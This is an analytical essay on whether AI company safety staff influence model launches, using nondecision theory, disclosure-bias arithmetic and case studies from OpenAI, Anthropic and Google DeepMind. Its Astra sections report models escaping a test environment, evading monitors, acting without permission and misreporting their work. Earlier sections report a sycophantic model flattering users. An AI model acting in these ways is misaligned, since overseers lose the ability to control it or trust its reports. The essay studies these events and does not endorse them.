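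It also helps to specify how an issue disappeared. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept of nondecisions mixes up covert control with a general bias in how a community works. An executive who quietly tells testers not to put their worries in writing is exercising covert control, and an investigator might find the instruction or somebody who received it. In a company where everybody takes fast releases for granted, there may be no instruction to find. Debnam also argued that the ordinary study of decisions supplies everything needed to study nondecisions. That seems right for the bank-transfer plan, because the manager did make a decision that an investigator could ask about, even if it never reached a review panel.

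By the time of Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), he and Frey, who had responded to his article, seem to agree that the research procedures Bachrach and Baratz had proposed were unsatisfactory, but that scholars could usefully study how policy is formed one issue at a time. Wolfinger also credited Frey with separating the idea of nondecisions from its ideological setting. Applied to AI companies, this approach would mean following particular plans from the first proposal, including those that never became launches, instead of asking in general whether safety staff have power.

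Friedrich's rule can also be tested. He expected hidden influence mainly where somebody had visibly forced a reversal at least once, since people who have seen a refusal have a reason to plan around the next one. Bachrach and Baratz similarly point out that threats lose credibility if nobody carries them out. A safety team that has never blocked anything therefore has a weaker claim to hidden influence than one that blocks a launch every year or two. After a refusal, product teams should start submitting more cautious proposals. If a strict reviewer leaves without a comparable replacement, some of the plans those teams had dropped should come back. If neither happens, it is reasonable to doubt that the safety team had much hidden influence. Wolfinger's worry about data still applies, though, because outsiders rarely see the proposals.

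### Kolter's two refusals

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, is the clearest example of the problem. O'Brien (2025) wrote in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that the four-person committee has the authority to halt a release, whereas Kolter described a weaker power to "request delays". He declined to say whether the committee had ever needed to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

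That was in November 2025. In May 2026, Kolter again gave no frequency but said that early contact means there are usually no surprises.

His remark fits Friedrich's rule, but it fits a much weaker committee equally well. Under Friedrich's rule, telling the committee about a model early lets OpenAI find out what would worry its members and deal with it long before they would need to request a delay. A weaker committee's members may instead get used to the model, or see only what management chooses to show them, and then approve it without being surprised. It is also possible that the models were safe enough that even a demanding committee had no reason to intervene.

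A committee can be useful to a company even if it never changes a launch. City Ethics' *Winter Reading* recalls the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of New Haven, Connecticut, where the mayor set up a Citizens Action Commission to help win acceptance for his city-centre redevelopment plans. Dahl wrote that the commission's existence and its regular endorsement of the administration's proposals made the programme look nonpartisan and took nearly all the force out of partisan attacks on it. OpenAI has a comparable reason to value Kolter's committee. O'Brien reported that regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let the company adopt a new business structure. If the committee approved every launch, it could be because OpenAI works hard to meet its standards or because the committee mostly provides reassurance.

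Knowing whether the committee had ever halted a release would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a demanding committee would have a 70% chance of having halted at least one release, and a committee that approves almost anything would have a 10% chance. A reader who started out thinking the two kinds equally likely would be 88% confident that the committee is demanding if the answer is yes, and 25% confident if it is no. A "no" would be evidence against the committee but not proof, because a demanding committee may never have needed to halt anything.

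Kolter's refusals give the reader no such help, because a chair who treats all proceedings as confidential would decline to answer regardless of whether the number was zero or ten. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that some of OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if the board took them seriously, or just words on paper. He didn't think anyone knew yet which they would be.

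### Failures that nobody hears about

Secrecy can hide the failures of safety staff as well as their successes, because most releases that somebody objects to probably don't lead to an obvious disaster. If executives overrule a tester and nothing bad happens, journalists have no event to write about and the company has no reason to bring it up. A contract may forbid the tester from talking about it, and even a tester who is free to speak would be describing a warning that did not come true.

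This affects what outsiders believe about the judgement of safety staff. Suppose executives overrule ten objections, and two of the ten releases cause visible harm. Journalists investigate those two and discover that staff had warned against them, but they hear about only one of the other eight. The public then knows of three overruled objections, and staff look right about two of them, although harm followed only two of their ten warnings.

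The other eight objections may have been sound despite the lower figure. A tester who sees a 20% chance of serious harm has good reason to object, even though no harm will follow about four times in five. Executives have a fuller record than the public, but they may draw the wrong lesson from the eight uneventful launches and take the next warning less seriously.

Successful objections are difficult to judge for a similar reason. If staff win a two-month delay, fix the model and release it without incident, nobody can observe what the unfixed model would have done. The launch could have been uneventful because the fix prevented harm or because the original model would have caused none.

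### Counting only the known cases

Wins and losses for safety staff may become public at very different rates. People who argue about safety jobs often compare the number of wins and losses they know of, and this difference could skew the comparison because it includes only cases that became public.

Take an invented company with 40 disputes over launches, of which safety staff win 30 and lose 10. What outsiders see depends on how often each kind of dispute comes out:

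| | Staff wins | Staff losses | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Public cases if 10% of wins and 60% of losses come out | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Public cases if 60% of wins and 10% of losses come out | 18 | 1 | 95% |

In the second row, a careful reader who collected every public case would conclude that staff lose two out of three disputes. If the disclosure rates were reversed, the same reader would think that staff almost always win, even though the company treats its staff the same way in both scenarios. Either pattern is plausible, since unhappy employees may tell reporters about losses, and the company may publicize wins to get credit for its caution.

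The ratio of wins to losses among public cases equals the true ratio multiplied by the reporting rate for wins and divided by the reporting rate for losses. In this example, the true ratio is 3 to 1. Multiplying 3 by 10% and dividing by 60% gives one half, or one public win for every two public losses. Reversing the rates gives 18 public wins for every public loss. If both rates were 20%, outsiders would hear of only 6 wins and 2 losses, but the ratio would still be 3 to 1. People who calculate a success rate directly from known cases are assuming that wins and losses are reported at the same rate.

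A longer list would not fix this. With 400 disputes and the rates in the second row, the public would know of 30 wins and 60 losses, and the apparent success rate would still be 33%. The larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, which is considerable with only nine public cases, but it would also make the incorrect rate look more reliable.

Suppose outsiders have found 3 wins and 6 losses, and are confident only that neither reporting rate is more than six times the other. The true record could be 30 wins and 10 losses, as in the table. It could also be 5 wins and 60 losses, if 60% of wins and 10% of losses become public. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 75%. To narrow this range, outsiders would need to estimate the reporting rates, for example by comparing a complete list of one year's disputes with the cases already public.

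Even a complete list of disputes would leave out plans managers dropped before anyone objected and concerns testers kept to themselves. Suppose managers at the same company abandoned 20 plans because they correctly expected staff to block them. Counting those as wins for staff raises the success rate from 30 out of 40 (75%) to 50 out of 60 (83%). If testers also kept quiet about 20 concerns because they correctly expected executives to dismiss them, counting those as losses lowers the rate to 50 out of 80 (about 63%).

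## What companies say about their own delays

Kolter would not say whether his committee had ever halted a release, but companies sometimes volunteer an explanation for a launch change, and in several well-known cases since 2025 they cited safety. A company knows more about its launches than outsiders do, but it also has a lot to gain or lose from what they believe. The value of its explanation therefore depends partly on whether the company would have given the same one if safety had played no part.

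### What a company gains and loses by crediting safety

A company can improve its reputation by delaying a model for safety, but not by delaying it because it is too slow or because chips are short. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company should get "a fair bit of credit", even while arguing that no private company should be making such decisions.

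Crediting safety also helps a company recruit and keep researchers who worry about its products. By August 2026 several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI had left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave unless the company paused some of its work. If Freedman is right, staff can delay a model without objecting to it, because executives who fear resignations will act first. The company would then announce a safety delay and have no reason to mention the resignations it feared.

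Governments are another audience. In August 2026 the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before release. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A company that visibly restrains itself can argue that it doesn't need strict rules, and the officials who write those rules may be more willing to listen to it.

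A safety delay can also advertise a model, since a model that is too dangerous to release must be powerful. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and that OpenAI saw selling models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Potential customers could infer from the restriction that the model was good at cybersecurity, which was what OpenAI wanted to sell them.

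But companies also have to consider how investors and customers might react. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings in 2026, and Jackson saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of unsafe models. Customers may switch to a rival that has no delay. They may also wonder whether the model they already use is safe, since the same company built it with much the same methods.

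A company that holds a model back and calls it unsafe runs little risk of a lawsuit, because no customer has used the model. If it releases a model over its testers' objections and somebody comes to harm, a published admission of those objections would help that person's lawyers. Companies are therefore likely to be much more willing to discuss warnings they heeded than warnings they overruled, so their own statements will probably overrepresent cases in which safety staff prevailed.

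A company also has good reason to credit safety for a delay without naming anyone. If OpenAI announced that a particular tester had stopped one launch, reporters would ask before the next one whether that tester had approved it, and executives would find the tester harder to overrule. A statement that names nobody is therefore only weak evidence that staff did nothing.

### The update that testers doubted

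The most useful company statement about staff objections concerns a launch that went ahead. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

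Before the launch, the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, but it included expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, despite the good results. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

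OpenAI attributed the doubts to "some expert testers" and the decision to "we". It is not clear that the testers were safety staff. OpenAI described the people who do this work as experienced model designers. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The admission is close to what lawyers call a statement against interest, which is easier to believe because it harms the speaker. By May 2 OpenAI could not deny that the update was bad, but it could have left out the testers, and readers would then have supposed that nobody at the company had noticed a problem. This makes it credible that some testers had noticed something and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. The details that soften the admission deserve less trust, because overriding "subjective" impressions is easier to forgive than overriding a warning, and OpenAI is the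 only source for how strongly the testers expressed their concerns.

Two employees also commented publicly, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both remarks help explain how the model went wrong, but neither explains who weighed the testers' doubts or how they did so.

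The counterfactual is unusually clear in this case because, by OpenAI's account, every signal except the testers' doubts favoured launching. If the company had held the update back, those doubts would have been the only reason. Outsiders know this because OpenAI launched despite the doubts and then had to explain the update's failure, which it would not have had to do if it had listened to the testers.

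The episode also led OpenAI to promise that it would block launches over deception and invented facts, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user figures looked good. It had previously used its tests for these behaviours more to track overall progress than to block launches. Less than a year and a half later, it cancelled a model partly because the model misreported its own work. If the promise contributed to that decision, the testers whom OpenAI overruled in 2025 may have influenced the 2026 cancellation more than the launch of the model they tested.

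### Two delays without a named objector

On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not release its open-weight model the following week as planned. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot withdraw it or add a missing filter after release. Altman pointed this out and said that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (quoted by Samaa TV). He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

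Neither Altman nor Aidan Clark, the vice president who oversaw the team, named anyone who had raised a concern. They said that "we" needed more time. Clark called the model "phenomenal" in its capabilities but said the team wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which could cover much more than safety.

OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its model before inviting comparison with a competitor. On the same day, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K2, a model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI had already postponed its model once, in June, when Altman explained the delay by saying that the team had achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing". The June and July explanations may both be true, but someone who saw only the July one would attribute the whole delay to safety.

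Still, Altman's argument about open weights is a good one, and it applied to this model more than to anything OpenAI had released in years. It makes extra testing plausible, but also makes it plausible that the company would have done the testing without anyone objecting, because an executive could see the difficulty as easily as a tester. Before crediting staff, one would want to know what the first round of tests found and who asked for a second.

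Anthropic gave a much fuller account of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026 only to selected organisations, for use in defending software against attack. Anthropic wrote in the system card that early signs during training had worried it, so it held a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use the model widely, the first time it had done so. The model passed, and an early version became available inside the company on February 24. Tests then showed a large jump in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wrote, "Based on these findings, we decided" to restrict the release.

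Anthropic again named no one on either side of its decision not to make the model generally available. It said that its Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, but that isn't the same as deciding who may use the model. In a more informative footnote, Anthropic said the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

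The footnote rules out one of the usual explanations, a written rule. It is also believable because it exposes Anthropic to criticism, since the company's policy would apparently have let it sell a model to everyone despite considering that too risky. If no rule required the restriction, it came from somebody's judgement, which could have been that of the staff who ran the tests or of executives who read the results and needed no persuading. The testers made a large difference compared with a company that never ran the tests, but Anthropic's account doesn't show whether they made more difference than testers who reported their results and then kept quiet would have.

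Later events allow a partial check of the stated reason. In April Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class to everyone. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement, was not among the trusted partners but found the risks credible. On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

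That is what one would expect if missing safeguards had been the obstacle. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed that the position had changed in less than three months. Anthropic was still withholding the strongest cyber abilities from ordinary customers after it had their attention, which fits the safety explanation better than a sceptic's possible explanation that it offered the product to a few prestigious partners first to build demand. This doesn't show whose idea the restriction was.

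### The Astra models, July to November 2026

OpenAI's Astra models went through several launch changes in five months, and OpenAI explained most of them in public. The main dates are:

- July: during a test, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.
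- August 7: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- August 18: OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.
- August 28: it restarted that run.
- September 1: it designated Astra as Critical.
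- September 3: it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.
- September 28: the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it.
- November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why OpenAI slowed down in August

In its notice of August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that test results from the previous few days, "in addition to expert assessments", had led "us" to the conclusion the night before. Staff or outside experts therefore contributed a judgement, but OpenAI named no individual and did not say whether anybody disagreed.

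The dates show that at least part of the slowdown cannot have resulted from the Critical finding, unless executives already expected it. The halt on code execution came straight after the Hugging Face incident and before August 7. In the same week as the notice, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week training pause had also followed the incident.

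Other changes can be attributed to the finding. OpenAI said that after August 7 it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and testing. It also applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra because the model might be Critical. These attributions are narrow, but they are better supported than any claim about the delay as a whole.

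OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about the incident. Its August 18 announcement listed the incident as the first of two developments that had added urgency to its work. On the same day, according to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The second statement is more flattering, since companies would rather seem to have planned ahead than reacted to an accident, but the timing of the halt supports the first.

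The written framework is also a strong candidate for the cause of the delay. It requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so once OpenAI could not rule that level out, it had to slow down or publicly break its own policy. Staff remain part of the explanation because someone had to decide what the test results meant.

OpenAI's description of the tests shows how much room there was for judgement. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried the model against well-defended software, and it broke through. A less careful team could have attributed the perfect score to leaked answers and stopped testing. But results this strong might have led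 almost any team to the same conclusion.

Either the incident or the finding alone would probably have caused some delay. Astra would still have done well on the cyber tests if the incident hadn't happened, and the framework would still have applied. OpenAI had also stopped some of its work before the finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" but did not say by how much, so outsiders can't divide the lost time between the two causes.

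Commercial and political motives are harder to rule out. OpenAI gave the news of the August 7 finding to Axios first and described its pause as "pacing", a word that echoed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that building tools for this kind of coordination was important. Altman wrote before the release that "caution is warranted", as quoted in TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. When Astra came out 27 days after the August notice, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

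That sequence of a warning followed by a triumphant launch looks a little like a marketing campaign, but it also fits a company finding a problem and fixing it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised from the start to release Astra eventually, so a launch after a few weeks does not show that the worry was false.

The computing and money spent are better evidence. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that only wanted publicity could have got it for much less money. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6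 Sol. If the figures are right, somebody did real work on the safeguards, though OpenAI did not say how much of it happened because of the delay.

OpenAI probably did not want to advertise the incident, which exposed weaknesses in the company's own security. It also gave executives a reason to spend money on protections that staff may have been requesting for months. If so, the incident and the staff's earlier work were both necessary, because executives acted as a result of the incident and the staff knew what to build. Proposals dated before July would show whether this happened.

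### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to do harder work with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It did poorly on tests of alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people want. It also tended to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the Journal's article as quoted by Reece (2026) in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

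Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement carried by Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The cancellation came after "researchers raised safety concerns", according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and NPR described it similarly. Jain's version and theirs may describe the same event, since the researchers who ran the tests presumably reported the results. But if the model missed a pass mark that OpenAI had set in advance, the company could have cancelled the launch without anyone objecting. Without a pass mark, somebody had to argue that the results were bad enough.

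Nobody named the person who decided. Jain, who leads the safety teams, gave the explanation, but that is weak evidence that her teams made the decision. Altman announced the open-weight delay himself, and a reader could as easily conclude that he ordered that one alone. Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, whoever announces it.

The framework explains this cancellation less well than it explains the August delay, because none of its three categories directly covers a model that gives users a false account of its work. It could apply indirectly, because OpenAI says that a model with Critical cyber abilities also needs protections against its own unauthorised actions. The company's 2025 promise to block launches over deception is a closer match, as is a process it described on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which requires a model to pass an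 alignment evaluation before employees can use it. Jain said there was a very high bar for anything that ships to users, but did not say which document set it.

Other Astra launches suggest that the bar was partly a matter of judgement. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI called this decline serious but still released the model, which it had found better behaved overall. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, and OpenAI added instructions in Codex that made these omissions much rarer.

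So OpenAI does not cancel every model that gets worse in some way, even when the model reports less honestly on its work. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse than the others, or its faults were harder to patch. Somebody at OpenAI must have weighed that, unless the company simply applied a numerical limit. The comparison makes it more likely that human judgement played a part, but it doesn't show whether the judgement was Jain's, her staff's or Altman's.

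Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back a model like this one. People who give an agent a long coding task want to know whether it finished, so a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports the results is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. A company with no safety staff might have delayed it once the first business customers complained, or earlier if product managers had noticed the same faults. The safety staff may have contributed by finding the faults earlier and measuring them well, which is valuable but less than stopping a launch that everybody else wanted.

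For the Astra models as a whole, the rival explanations and the evidence that would separate them are as follows:

| Explanation | What supports it | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Cyber tests before August 7; Jain's description of GPT-6.1's scores | Pass marks that OpenAI set before it ran the tests |
| Staff concern | "Expert assessments" in August; reports that researchers raised concerns in September | Dated recommendations from staff, including those that executives rejected |
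| Written framework | OpenAI set the Critical threshold in 2023, and it applied to Astra | For GPT-6.1, the rule that its results broke |
| The July incident | OpenAI halted some research at once, before the Critical finding | Plans from before July for the same safeguards |
| Commercial or political motives | Expected stock market listings; the developer conference; calls for a slower pace | The date of each decision, and what executives expected it to cost |

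Most of the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations is inside OpenAI. The dates are the most useful public evidence, and they are more useful for August than for September.

### Publicity, and what the cancellation cost

Jackson predicted that people would accuse OpenAI of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors and the public. The accusation has some basis because, as Jackson acknowledged, AI executives have often talked about the dangers of their products in ways that make them sound impressive. Earlier in September, Altman had joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Shipping a more deceptive model a few weeks later would have been embarrassing, and cancelling it made his appeal look sincere.

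The news also drew suspicion because it broke on the eve of DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's article, which included an interview with Jain, so that nobody would come expecting GPT-6.1. That seems plausible, but it explains when OpenAI announced the cancellation, not why it cancelled the model. A company with excellent reasons for cancelling a model would still want its customers to hear about it before the conference.

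In reply to the accusation, Jackson argued that the cancellation hurt OpenAI, which made it an unlikely way to seek publicity. OpenAI lost a new flagship just before its most important event for developers, and users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors were already uneasy about safety problems, and OpenAI would have known this. Reece also expected developers to be disappointed, and the price and quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had drawn some of them.

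How persuasive this is depends on how much OpenAI lost, which was probably a moderate amount. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It was advertising more than 20 launches for DevDay. It also planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, so it kept the most expensive part of the work. Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so for many of them the cancellation may have meant waiting about a month.

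Even a moderate loss counts against the idea that OpenAI invented the problem. The company would have had to give up sales, worry its investors and tell the public that its newest model deceived people, all for a reputation for caution that it could have sought in less damaging ways. More likely, the tests did go badly. But the loss is much weaker evidence of who inside the company responded to them. It would have been the same whether the chief executive read the scores and cancelled the launch within the hour or gave in after two weeks of argument with the safety team.

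Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called companies' willingness to stop a release great news, but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Barez also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

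Barez's request applies even to simple facts, such as when OpenAI's leaders decided to cancel GPT-6.1. Neither Reuters nor Jackson reported the date. It matters because on September 28, the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published findings that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had taken unauthorised hostile actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. If OpenAI made the decision before it knew of those findings, they can't have been the cause. If it decided afterwards, the institute may deserve some of the credit that readers gave to Jain's team.

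## What current and former staff say

When companies announce a delay, they rarely name the people who objected or the person who decided. Employees could name them, and since 2024 several have talked publicly about how their companies treat safety. Most mix what they saw with what colleagues told them and what they concluded, so a reader has to separate these before using an account as evidence about a launch.

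### People who left

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to The Decoder.

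Leike knew first-hand about the disagreements and the fights over computing power. His "backseat" remark is a conclusion about the whole company, and he didn't say how much of it was based on what colleagues in other teams told him. He also didn't name any launch. His team did long-term research, and a company can deny such a team computing power while its product testers still delay models, or fund the team generously and ignore the testers. His posts are therefore good evidence of a dispute over resources but weak evidence about who influenced releases.

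Steven Adler came closer to describing a launch change in an October 2025 opinion piece for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, while leading OpenAI's product safety team, he discovered that a prominent customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to write sexual stories, some involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, Adler wrote, "we" prohibited erotic uses of the models.

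Adler was there for the discovery and the debate, though he didn't say who produced the 30% figure. The ban restricted models that customers were already using rather than changing one launch, but "adult mode" would have relaxed this kind of rule more than four years later. Without his team, OpenAI might have found the problem later. It is harder to show that the ban depended on the team's arguments, because sexual stories about children would have alarmed lawyers and executives at almost any company. Adler's "we" also doesn't make clear who was on the other side of the debate or who ended it.

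In the same article, Adler criticised OpenAI for releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. He had left by January, when *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his departure, so he did not see the decision being made. He relied on OpenAI's account of the episode and added that a test for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing. Other researchers can check that estimate, but they cannot learn from it what OpenAI's testers said before the launch.

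Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, took part in the discussions about GPT-2, a language model that the company released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. In March 2025 OpenAI described that approach as "outsized caution". According to Fortune (2025), the company attributed some of the excess to safety and policy staff who had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and argued that the staged release was consistent with the gradual approach it now recommends.

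Brundage named a specific launch, GPT-2, and had a part in it, which is rare among critics of these companies. OpenAI wanted to present the cautious release as a mistake and Brundage wanted to defend it, but neither seems to have disputed that safety and policy staff influenced it. Their agreement on this is more convincing because they were arguing about something else. It still doesn't show that OpenAI would have released GPT-2 all at once without those staff, since its executives may have been just as worried. Brundage was also recalling events from six years earlier.

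Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He researched how to train models, so he was not safety staff. In *Anthropic researcher resigns*, Nolan (2026) quoted him accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had seen for himself that models recognise when someone is testing them, and called this a daily fact of the work. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected pressure to race would make companies cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His warning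 is therefore a prediction, and he did not tie it to a particular launch. His post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned, and most people who saw it probably never read the interview.

### People who stayed

Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, gave a more favourable picture in December 2025. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that before any launch, the company tests models for harms such as inciting violence or helping to write suicide notes, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". He also called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level.

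Shah is in a good position to know that these tests take place. But his remark about bad numbers describes what the company would do, and he gave no example of a model it had held back, so the remark could be true even if the company had never stopped a launch. He also seems to use "we" for Google DeepMind as a whole, because the tests he described cover present-day harms and his own team works mainly on dangers from more advanced AI.

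Shah explained more specifically why safety staff get only a few changes at a time. Gemini, Google's main model, has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, including speed and the number of languages it speaks, and retraining it to improve one can damage others. Filters outside the model are much easier to update. Shah advised people to think of companies as apathetic, and to bring them a precise proposal with evidence that it won't harm anything else they care about. If he is right, many of the changes that staff win will be filters, which are hard to trace.

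On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, described a different route to influence. Nanda said that senior people in a large company are busy and rely on advisers, so a technical expert with a reputation for neutrality can affect many decisions. Shah, according to Nanda, had been "very influential" in this way. Nanda also said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the company's early warning for help with cyberattacks, which created "a lot of energy and interest" in preparing protections before a later model became dangerous.

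Nanda reports to Shah and has presumably watched him advise people, but did not describe any decision that Shah had changed. Nanda also did not say that the warning delayed or restricted Gemini 2.5 Pro. The warning is still the most useful lead in either interview, because somebody with access to Google's files could check which protections the company started building after it, and who asked for them.

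Saachi Jain's explanation of why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra also came from a current employee and concerned a specific launch. But she was speaking for the company, so her account has the same weaknesses as its other statements.

### Why some people speak and others don't

People who lose an argument about a launch are more likely to leave than people who win one, and people who leave are more likely to talk. Suppose 100 employees lost such an argument, 100 won, and none of them lies or exaggerates. Forty of the losers resign, as do ten of the winners for other reasons. One in four of those who leave speaks publicly, compared with one in twenty of those who stay. The public then hears from 13 losers and 7 winners. If confidentiality stops everyone who stayed from discussing launches, the public hears from 10 losers and only 2 or 3 winners.

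Few people have spoken out. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at leading AI companies since 2023. During the 2024 departures from OpenAI, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that most employees seemed content. Some may have won arguments about how the company released its models, but others may never have argued about it or may not have cared.

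Staff can also publish general fears more easily than the details of a launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founders of Anthropic and other people who work at AI companies, more than 1,100 in all, publicly urged Washington to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their open letter contained no secrets. An employee who wrote that a particular executive had overruled a particular tester in March would be accusing a colleague and probably breaking a confidentiality agreement. Attribution depends on such details, and staff who won an internal dispute have to leave them out just as those who lost do.

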